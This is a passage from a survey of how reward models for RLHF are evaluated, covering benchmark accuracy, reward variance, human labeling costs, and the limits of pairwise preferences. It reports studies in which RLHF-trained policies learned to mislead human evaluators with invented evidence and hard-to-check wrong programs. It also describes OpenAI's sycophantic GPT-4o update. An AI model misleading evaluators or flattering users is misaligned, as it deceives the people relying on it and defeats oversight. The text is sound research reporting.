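| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| *No further training* | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
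| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models produced a policy that did no better than the starting policy. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, so users would choose it over the worst about 56% of the time.

Of the measures tested, accuracy on human votes predicted the policies' scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. Counting only a reward model's weaker categories of prompt raised the correlation to 0.80. Correctness scores were less predictive but still useful, especially in mathematics. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' scores.

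Measures of how well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots in the vote data had almost no predictive value. A reward model can get this ranking right by averaging over thousands of prompts while making many mistakes on individual pairs, and training depends on those individual comparisons. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model ranked the chatbots almost exactly as voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but had the lowest accuracy of the nine models on individual votes.

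With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Choosing the best of many measures also makes it look better than it really is. The result depends heavily on the two Athene models, which Frick and some of the same colleagues had built. Calculated directly from the table, the correlation is 0.71 for all nine models and 0.28 without those two. The negative result for RewardBench is just as unreliable, because all nine models were chosen from among its high scorers.

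DPO is also an easy test for a reward model. Each reward model scored only responses that the policy produced before any optimization, so the policy could not drift toward responses that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues say that PPO may have different requirements.

### Accuracy and policy regret

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested PPO, using a reward model in place of human judges. They trained ten reward models on copies of the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They then used each in turn as the "golden" reward model and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations from only ten trained models.

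Their measure of policy quality compares training against the substitute with training against the golden model itself:

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

$J$ is a policy's average golden score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained against the substitute, and $\pi^*$ is the policy trained against the golden model. If the average golden score starts at 1 and reaches 5 with the golden model but only 4 with the substitute, the result is 0.75, or three quarters of the possible gain. The missing quarter is one way to express the policy's regret.

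Accuracy on RewardBench prompts correlated with this measure at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Calibration had almost no predictive value, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. Five responses per prompt instead of two helped slightly, although for PPO the advantage disappeared when the total number of comparisons stayed fixed.

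Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would show in the simple case that Gao and colleagues considered, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Let $d$ be the share of an increase in score that reflects real improvement. Accuracy on random pairs then determines $d$ exactly:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}.$$

The value of $d$ is only 0.10 at 60% accuracy, rising to 0.35 at 70%, 0.65 at 80% and 0.90 at 90%. Developers could judge the value of further optimization from a benchmark score if real errors followed this curve, but some combinations in the experiments didn't fit it. Even at similar accuracy, the golden score hardly fell under heavy best-of-n sampling with one golden model, but fell for nearly every substitute with another.

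These reward models differed only in how many labels were flipped at random. Reward models used in practice also differ in base model, prompts and biases, so accuracy should predict their usefulness less well than it did here.

### Why training can be slow with an accurate reward model

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy training also depends on the distance between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) showed that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to generate.

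Suppose a policy answers a prompt with a good response half the time and an ordinary one half the time, and almost never with a terrible one. Two reward models score the responses as follows:

| Response | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.0 |
| Terrible | 0.00 | 0.5 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B puts the terrible response above the ordinary one, so its accuracy is 67%. Reward variance is the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score. Under model A, both common responses are 0.005 from the average, so the variance is 0.000025. Under model B, they are 0.5 from the average, so the variance is 0.25.

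In the simplest kind of policy, training raises a response's weight at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. For the good response, this is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 with model A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with model B, so the policy improves 100 times as fast with the less accurate model. Model B's mistake does no harm here because the terrible response is too rare to matter at first, and the average rises above its score as soon as the policy begins to improve.

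Multiplying model A's scores by 100 would remove the difference on this prompt, but it would also scale the scores on every other prompt, including those where model A already separates the common responses well. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long.

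The experiments tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. Another reward model used ArmoRM's scores squeezed closer together, which lowered their variance but kept their order, so it was still perfectly accurate.

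| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Half and half | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| ArmoRM | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

A perfectly accurate reward model whose rewards had been squeezed to lower their variance improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models increased the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation,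 at 0.94. The correlation for accuracy was negative partly because the experiment included the perfectly accurate model with low variance.

Accuracy mattered more later in training. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward stopped rising sooner and could eventually fall. Variance therefore mainly affects how fast a policy improves, while accuracy affects how much it can improve. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for it, regardless of variance. This may be one reason benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

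The table also shows how a benchmark can favor the wrong reward model. Of the trained models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate on UltraFeedback responses and the least accurate on the policy's own. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on the policy's own responses. But their reward models differed only in random label noise, which probably affects accuracy on every kind of response. Razin and colleagues' models differed in where their training responses came from, as reward models from different developers do.

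In another experiment with four public reward models and several policies, the best reward model depended on the policy. A single ranking of reward models therefore can't show which is best for each policy, however good the labels are.

### Tests from 2026

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models that covered a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They used RLOO, which takes less compute than PPO, and again treated ArmoRM's scores as the truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, and measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 gave similar results. The four policies came from three model families, so many of the pairings probably combined a policy and a reward model of different lineages, which may have weakened the correlation.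 Developers who pick a reward model from a leaderboard face the same problem.

The paper also explains why some ranking mistakes do no harm. Training makes a response more likely only if it scores above the policy's current average. Suppose the average is 0.5, and a reward model gives the worse of two responses 0.2 and the better one 0.1. The ranking is wrong, but training will normally make both responses less likely. Shang and colleagues therefore proposed "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a mistake if the worse response scores below the average. It usually predicted policy improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was below 0.4.

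Some reward model errors can even help training. In one simulation, the best response earns a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy writes the mediocre response 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time, the mediocre response's weight initially grows about 90 times as fast as the best one's. The policy then settles on the mediocre response and may take very long to switch to the best one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this delay, but an ordinary benchmark would penalize the model for every pair in which the mediocre response should beat a bad one.

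Other recent work also found weak links between benchmark accuracy and downstream results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce a better policy. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model led the policy to write longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual tastes, reports that the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and downstream results was only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO.

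Lai and colleagues give the clearest example of judges with nearly identical benchmark results producing opposite outcomes. They trained a Qwen3-8B policy with rewards from two LLM judges that write out their reasoning before choosing a response.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 pairs | PPE human votes | Right choice for the wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
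| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% | 40.0% | Kept improving |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% | 59.0% | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, so neither the benchmarks nor the training curve gave any sign of the collapse. Lai and colleagues trace it to the judges' reasoning. In one example, a judge correctly picks a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but does so because of its bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to write bullet points instead of sympathetic replies.

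Across the judges Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy, depending on the benchmark. The share of choices that were right for the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. This higher correlation is probably too optimistic, because the comparison covered only a few judges, including some that the researchers had trained to give better reasons, and the one collapsed run could account for much of the pattern. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasoning matched them. The method can't be applied directly to an ordinary reward model, which returns only a number, with no reasons to check.

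## Checking a reward model with new human judgments

A benchmark tests a reward model on responses that somebody else chose. A more direct test uses responses from the current optimized policy. The developer samples pairs of these responses, asks people who can't see the reward model's scores to pick the better response in each pair, and counts how often the reward model scored that response higher.

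The choice of pairs determines what the test can find. If both responses come from the optimized policy, the agreement rate shows whether further training would move the policy toward responses people prefer. If one comes from the optimized policy and the other from the starting policy, the test shows whether the rise in score was real. Suppose the optimized policy's response scores 2 points higher in every pair, so that the Bradley–Terry model predicts it will win 88% of the time. If people choose it only 65% of the time, the policy has improved, but by about 0.6 points instead of 2.

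The developer also needs a second person to label some of the pairs, because the reward model's agreement rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people agree with each other.

### How many labels the test needs

To estimate an agreement rate $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

labels. For a rate of 70% and a margin of two percentage points, this is 2,017.

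Rare failures hardly affect the agreement rate, so they need a separate test in which people read single responses and flag the unacceptable ones. If a share $f$ of the policy's responses are failures, the chance that $n$ responses contain none is $(1-f)^n$. When $f$ is 0.1%, this chance falls below 5% at 2,995 responses. About 3,000 responses without a failure therefore rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the sample contains one failure, the same conclusion requires about 4,700 responses.

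| Goal | Labels | Cost at $1.30 each |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate 70% agreement to within 4 points | 500 | $650 |
| Estimate 70% agreement to within 2 points | 2,000 | $2,600 |
| Estimate 70% agreement to within 1 point | 8,100 | $10,500 |
| Rule out failures above 1%, none seen | 300 | $390 |
| Rule out failures above 0.1%, none seen | 3,000 | $3,900 |
| Rule out failures above 0.01%, none seen | 30,000 | $39,000 |

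Banerjee and colleagues used an estimate of $10 a label. At that price, the 2,000-label test would cost $20,000 and the 3,000-label test $30,000.

These numbers are minimums because the formulas treat every label as independent, while a labeler with unusual tastes affects every pair he or she judges. If each person labels 20 pairs and the correlation between one person's results is 0.05, the usual correction multiplies the number of labels needed by $1+19\times0.05$, or almost 2. A developer who wants two-point precision on each of ten kinds of prompt also needs ten times as many labels.

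### Why the test must be repeated

The results apply only to the policy that wrote the responses. If a kind of bad response makes up 0.05% of that policy's output, a sample of 3,000 has a 22% chance of containing none. If the reward model overrates these responses, the next round of training can make them common, even if the earlier check found no problem.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares Anthropic's reward model with human judgments of the policy at different points in training. Crowdworkers held conversations in which two snapshots of the policy each offered a response at every step, and chose between the two responses. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess, and compared them with ratings calculated from the reward model's scores. The policy improved according to the crowdworkers,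 but significantly less than the reward model's scores implied.

Much of the gap arose because the reward model and the crowdworkers evaluated different text. The reward model had scored single responses at the end of conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers judged conversations that the snapshots had helped to write. Having the reward model score the crowdworkers' conversations removed a significant part of the gap, so a fair test has to score exactly the text that people judged.

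The researchers suggest two further causes. The reward model may have misjudged the policy's responses, or the gaps between scores may not be additive. For example, if a reward model correctly puts A 2 points above B and B 2 points above C, its scores imply that people prefer A to C 98% of the time. That figure may be too high even though both smaller gaps are right.

Accuracy also fell as the responses got better. The final reward model, trained on all the data, correctly ranked 74% of test pairs from the earliest models, 70% from models that used best-of-n sampling, and 67% from policies trained with RLHF. People also find better responses harder to tell apart, so part of the drop may not be due to the reward model. Still, a developer who had tested it only on the earliest pairs would have overestimated its accuracy on the newest ones by 7 points.

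Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly every week. Running both the 2,000-label and the 3,000-label test at that pace would cost $6,500 a week, or about $340,000 a year. The labels would still be useful as on-policy training data, but a pair used for training can't be used as a test again.

### Using half the data to check the other half

Because human tests are slow and expensive, Anthropic's researchers also tried a check that needs no new labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one reward model and had the other score the results. If a policy exploits a mistake that only the first reward model makes, its score from that model rises faster than its score from the other.

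The two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy a higher average score than the other did. The researchers repeated the experiment with models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that larger reward models were more robust. The gap shows that the training reward model had begun to score the policy too highly, but not that the policy had started to get worse.

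People might have found the scores too optimistic well before 150,000 samples, because the two reward models can share mistakes, as the researchers warn. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so if those workers favored confident answers, both reward models would learn to favor them too. All of Anthropic's reward models were also pretrained in the same way, first on ordinary text and then on comparisons made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

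In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization results, reward models that shared a pretraining seed with the one being checked revealed less than half as much of its over-optimism as models with a different seed. A developer can therefore make the split-data test stricter by building the second reward model on a different base model, although the second model would still learn any bias in the labels.

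Anthropic's researchers found another useful warning sign by comparing the reward model's scores for the policy's responses with its scores for responses in the training data. The policy's scores stayed within the usual range on ordinary requests, but on requests meant to provoke harmful replies they reached the top of the range, where the reward model had seen few examples. Policies from that stage of the project had learned to give exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

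### Two reward models against human votes in 2026

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two recent reward models with human choices. The DualEval method ranks chatbots by combining tests with known answers and reward model scores on open-ended prompts, so its results depend on how well those scores match people's preferences. One reward model, from Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on more than five million human comparisons. The other is a public 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork's second generation. Both scored the same pairs, and the researchers left out ties.

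| Kind of prompt | Pairs | Arena's model | Skywork's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

With so few pairs, the margins of error are about 4 to 8 points. Arena's model is clearly better on coding, mathematics and everyday requests, but its 6-point lead on expert knowledge could be due to chance. On coding, Skywork's model scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and its margin of error extends down to about that level.

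The public model's results are much lower than expected from Skywork's own tests. On a private set of human-labeled pairs, Liu and colleagues measured agreement of 71.0% for a model in the same family with 1.7 billion parameters, 75.6% for one with 4 billion and 81.2% for one with 8 billion, built on Llama. The 8-billion-parameter model in DualEval is built on Qwen, so the comparison isn't exact, but it would still be expected to beat the smaller model's 71.0%. It scored lower than that on all four kinds of prompt. Skywork's labelers could use search engines and other tools, while Arena's voters are members of the public, and the two groups may simply have preferred different things.

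If most of the five million comparisons used to train Arena's model came from the same website as the test votes, the model had an advantage, and its accuracy shows only that it can predict new votes similar to those it was trained on. The test also used answers from ordinary chatbots, so neither reward model's result shows how accurate its scores would remain on answers from a policy trained to maximize them.

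The choice of reward model greatly affected the chatbot rankings. On everyday requests, where DualEval had no tests with known answers, the rankings of 18 chatbots based on the two reward models had a correlation of only 0.25. Adding tests with known answers brought the correlation to 0.96 for coding, 0.99 for mathematics and 0.84 for expert knowledge. Much of this agreement came from the known answers, which don't make the Skywork model's scores any more accurate.

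### Whether people can judge the optimized responses

All of these tests treat the human choice as correct. Optimization could make that assumption false, because a policy that learns to exploit a reward model's weaknesses may also exploit the weaknesses in human judgment that the reward model learned. The reward model and the new labelers would then favor the same wrong response.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. (The lead author is not the Wen of *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.) In the reading task, a policy was given a question about a long story and two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but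 the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

The team trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. For the reading task, they trained one policy against a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two easiest test cases. This imitated the students, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which policy had written them.

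| Setting | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved of the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong, so the increase there can't come from a change in which questions the policy failed.

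The evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and made arguments that contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and misled people far less often.

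### A disputed experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the policies had little chance to learn the right answers on the reading task. The code cut each story off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of questions could no longer be answered. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, the policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. The programming setup had a milder version of the problem, cutting off about a third of the task descriptions.

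They then gave the policy and the reward model the whole story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy had stayed at around 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the story as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the whole story accounts for most of the improvement. Even with the cuts, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts.

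Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended leaving the information out as deliberate, since human evaluators also work with limited information. This is a reasonable defense of the reward model, because nobody can check a 5,000-token story properly in three minutes. But it doesn't explain why the policy had no access to the story, which a developer who wanted correct answers would have provided.

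The rerun covered only one of the three settings and included no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether the repaired policy would still mislead people when its answers were wrong. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they argue that the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so. The human error rates still measure how people judged these particular outputs, and they show that a short, unaided check can fail badly when a policy has learned to produce arguments without being able to determine the answer.

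### Measuring the evaluators' mistakes

A developer can measure how often a policy fools its evaluators by including questions with known answers. Let $a$ be the share of outputs that evaluators approve, $t$ the share of correct outputs they approve and $f$ the share of wrong outputs they approve. The share of outputs that are actually correct is then

$$c=\frac{a-f}{t-f}.$$

Suppose evaluators approve 70% of all outputs and 90% of correct ones. If they also approve 41% of wrong outputs ($f$ = 0.41), as they did before RLHF with the task-specific reward, about 59% of outputs are correct. If they approve 65% of wrong outputs, as they did afterwards, only 20% are correct. Using the old value of $f$ would almost triple the estimated share of correct outputs, so the developer has to measure $f$ again on the optimized policy's own outputs.

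Missed failures also weaken the 3,000-label test. If evaluators accept 65% of failures, they catch only 35%, so 3,000 responses without a reported failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 8,600 responses. Careful checks may also cost more than $1.30 each. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgment on the reading task and up to $9 on the programming task.

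Many preference questions have no known answer, and for these the choice of evaluators can change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets. This reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A two-point margin of error covers only chance variation in the sample, not differences caused by the choice of evaluators.

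People can also be satisfied with a response for bad reasons. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Measured by satisfaction alone, the training would have looked successful.

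### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

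The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes favor agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also increased it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

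The test results before release mostly looked good. OpenAI ran the model on its usual evaluation datasets, which cover chat, personality and abilities such as mathematics and coding, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the existing version. The users given the new model seemed to like it.

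The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because it relied on evidence similar to that behind the reward itself. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how people used the product. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings encourages flattery, and testing with the same kind of ratings makes the flattering model look better. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

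OpenAI's expert testers talk with each new model before release, and some of them said that this one felt "slightly off". But they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favorable test results, and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

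By Sunday, April 27, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's post about the withdrawal, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A single rating can't measure long-term satisfaction, because someone may enjoy a flattering answer and later regret acting on it.

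OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its approval process for releases and said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. It did not say how serious a tester's doubts would have to be to stop a release that users liked.

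## What pairwise comparisons cannot determine

Pairwise comparisons cannot settle some questions, however many a developer collects, because different rewards can lead people to make exactly the same choices. The users who liked the flattering version of GPT-4o were presumably answering honestly. OpenAI could have collected far more of their choices, or asked them to take longer over each one, without learning whether the new version was better for them.

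### Rewards that fit the same choices

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what could be learned about a reward from unlimited data. They grouped together rewards that would produce the same data and so cannot be told apart, however much of it is collected. This ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards in a group lead to the same policy.

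Comparisons reveal more about the rewards when people make mistakes. If people always choose the response with the higher reward, their choices show only the order of the rewards. If they err at the rates the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the error rates also show how far apart the rewards are.

The distances between rewards matter when a policy is unsure of an answer. Labelers might rank a correct answer first, an admission of uncertainty second and a wrong answer last. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a guess that is right half the time is worth 0.5 on average. The policy should then admit uncertainty if the admission is worth 0.9, and guess if it is worth 0.1. If the labelers never make mistakes, they give the same ranking in both cases, so their comparisons can't determine which value is right.

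Now suppose the correct answer beats the admission in 60% of labels, and the admission beats the wrong answer in 90%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gaps are 0.41 and 2.20. If the wrong answer is worth 0 and the correct answer 1, the admission is worth 2.20/2.60, or 0.84, so the policy should guess only when it is more than 84% sure.

Skalse and colleagues prove the general version of this result for tasks with many steps. If people compare stretches of behavior of any length, and their errors follow the logistic formula, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. If people compare only complete episodes, rewards can also shift from one step to another without affecting the comparisons. For example, adding 4 points for reaching a halfway point and subtracting 4 for leaving it changes neither an episode's total (ignoring discounting)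 nor the best policy. Error-free comparisons determine less about the rewards, and Skalse and colleagues single them out as insufficient for finding the best policy when outcomes are uncertain.

A chat reward model scores each response as a whole, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt mainly leave undetermined a constant that can be added to all the scores for that prompt. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt. Comparing responses to different prompts would fix these constants relative to each other, but it's not obvious what someone means by preferring a recipe to a legal answer.

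Comparisons also do not determine the reward for events that could not occur in the setting where people made the comparisons. If labelers only saw a chatbot talk, their choices do not constrain the reward for deleting a file. Once developers give the chatbot access to files, that reward depends entirely on how the reward model generalizes.

These results assume that people compare each pair many times, since one label isn't enough to estimate that 60% of people prefer a response. Chatbot Arena comes close to this when it ranks chatbots. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In reward-model training, a response typically appears in one comparison, so the network has to estimate the 60% from comparisons of other responses that it has learned to treat as similar. Even the distances that are identifiable in theory therefore depend on this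 learned similarity.

### When the assumed model of choice is wrong

The Bradley–Terry formula is an assumption about how people choose. Sun and colleagues give one set of conditions that produces it: every response has a true value, each labeler adds a personal bias to each response's value and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between a labeler's two biases follows a logistic distribution.

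Changing only the shape of that distribution often makes little difference. With a normal distribution, which gives the older Thurstone model, the gaps in the example above become 0.25 and 1.28, and admitting uncertainty is worth 0.83 instead of 0.84.

Labelers' biases matter much more if they point in the same direction. When 90% of labelers share a false belief, their agreement counts in the formula as strong evidence of a high reward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid. A person compares two short clips. In clip A, the robot goes to the left edge. In clip B, it takes a longer path toward the treasure. The person prefers clip A because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. A learning method that assumes the person understands the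 grid will infer that the left edge is valuable.

The older assumption, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, is that people add up the rewards within each clip and ignore what comes next. This doesn't fit the example either. Each step costs 1 point, so the clips score −1 and −2, and everyone should prefer A whatever they believe about the grid. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its rewards plus the person's estimate of what will follow:

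$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T).$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $V$ is the value the person expects from the final state onward. Fitting $r$ and $V$ together puts the mistaken belief into $V$ and leaves the goal in $r$. This provably recovers a reward matching the person's preferences between complete futures, provided that such a reward exists and that people judge a clip by how they imagine it continuing.

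An ordinary chat reward model has nothing like $V$. If labelers believe that a useless remedy works, they will prefer responses that recommend it, and the reward model will score those responses highly. The labelers want to get well, but their comparisons don't separate that wish from their false belief, and more labels from people with the same belief only make the reward model more confident. This can happen even when nobody has trained a policy to mislead the evaluators.

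*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examines how errors in a model of human behavior affect the reward a system learns from demonstrations rather than comparisons. It proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. This worst case may not be typical, though. Under further assumptions, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error, and in the paper's experiments, better models of people consistently led to better rewards.

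Inferring what people want from their choices requires an assumption about how they choose. Someone who always picks A may want A, or may want B and always choose badly, and the choices look the same. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recount a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favoring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second possibility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which would give more weight to choices made after longer thought.

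### Why a popular answer can leave people worse off

Even if everyone knows exactly what is good for them, pooling their choices loses information. Say that answer A makes 60% of people better off by 1, compared with answer B, and 40% worse off by 5. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model puts it 0.41 above B. But giving everyone A changes average welfare by

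$$0.6\times 1-0.4\times 5=-1.4.$$

If the 40% lost only 0.1 each, A would raise average welfare by 0.56, but the labels would be the same. No training method can distinguish these two cases using only the labels.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that even unlimited comparisons can't always recover the order of responses by average benefit. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on users' pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which spares most users a minor annoyance but may deprive others of the chance to go to college.

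The outcome would be different if people made more mistakes when they cared less. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, those who gain 1 from answer A choose it 73% of the time, and those who lose 5 choose it 0.7% of the time. Overall, A wins only 44% of comparisons, so B gets the higher reward. Strong feelings count for more here because they make people more consistent. A developer who doesn't know how people make mistakes therefore can't tell how much the comparisons already reflect the losers' larger stake.

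Another option is to ask people how much better one answer is. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares learns the average rating, which would solve the problem if one person's 5 meant the same as another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that comparing benefits between people requires a moral justification that utility theory alone doesn't supply. Most developers don't face this question because they discard the strength of each preference before training.

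### Borda count

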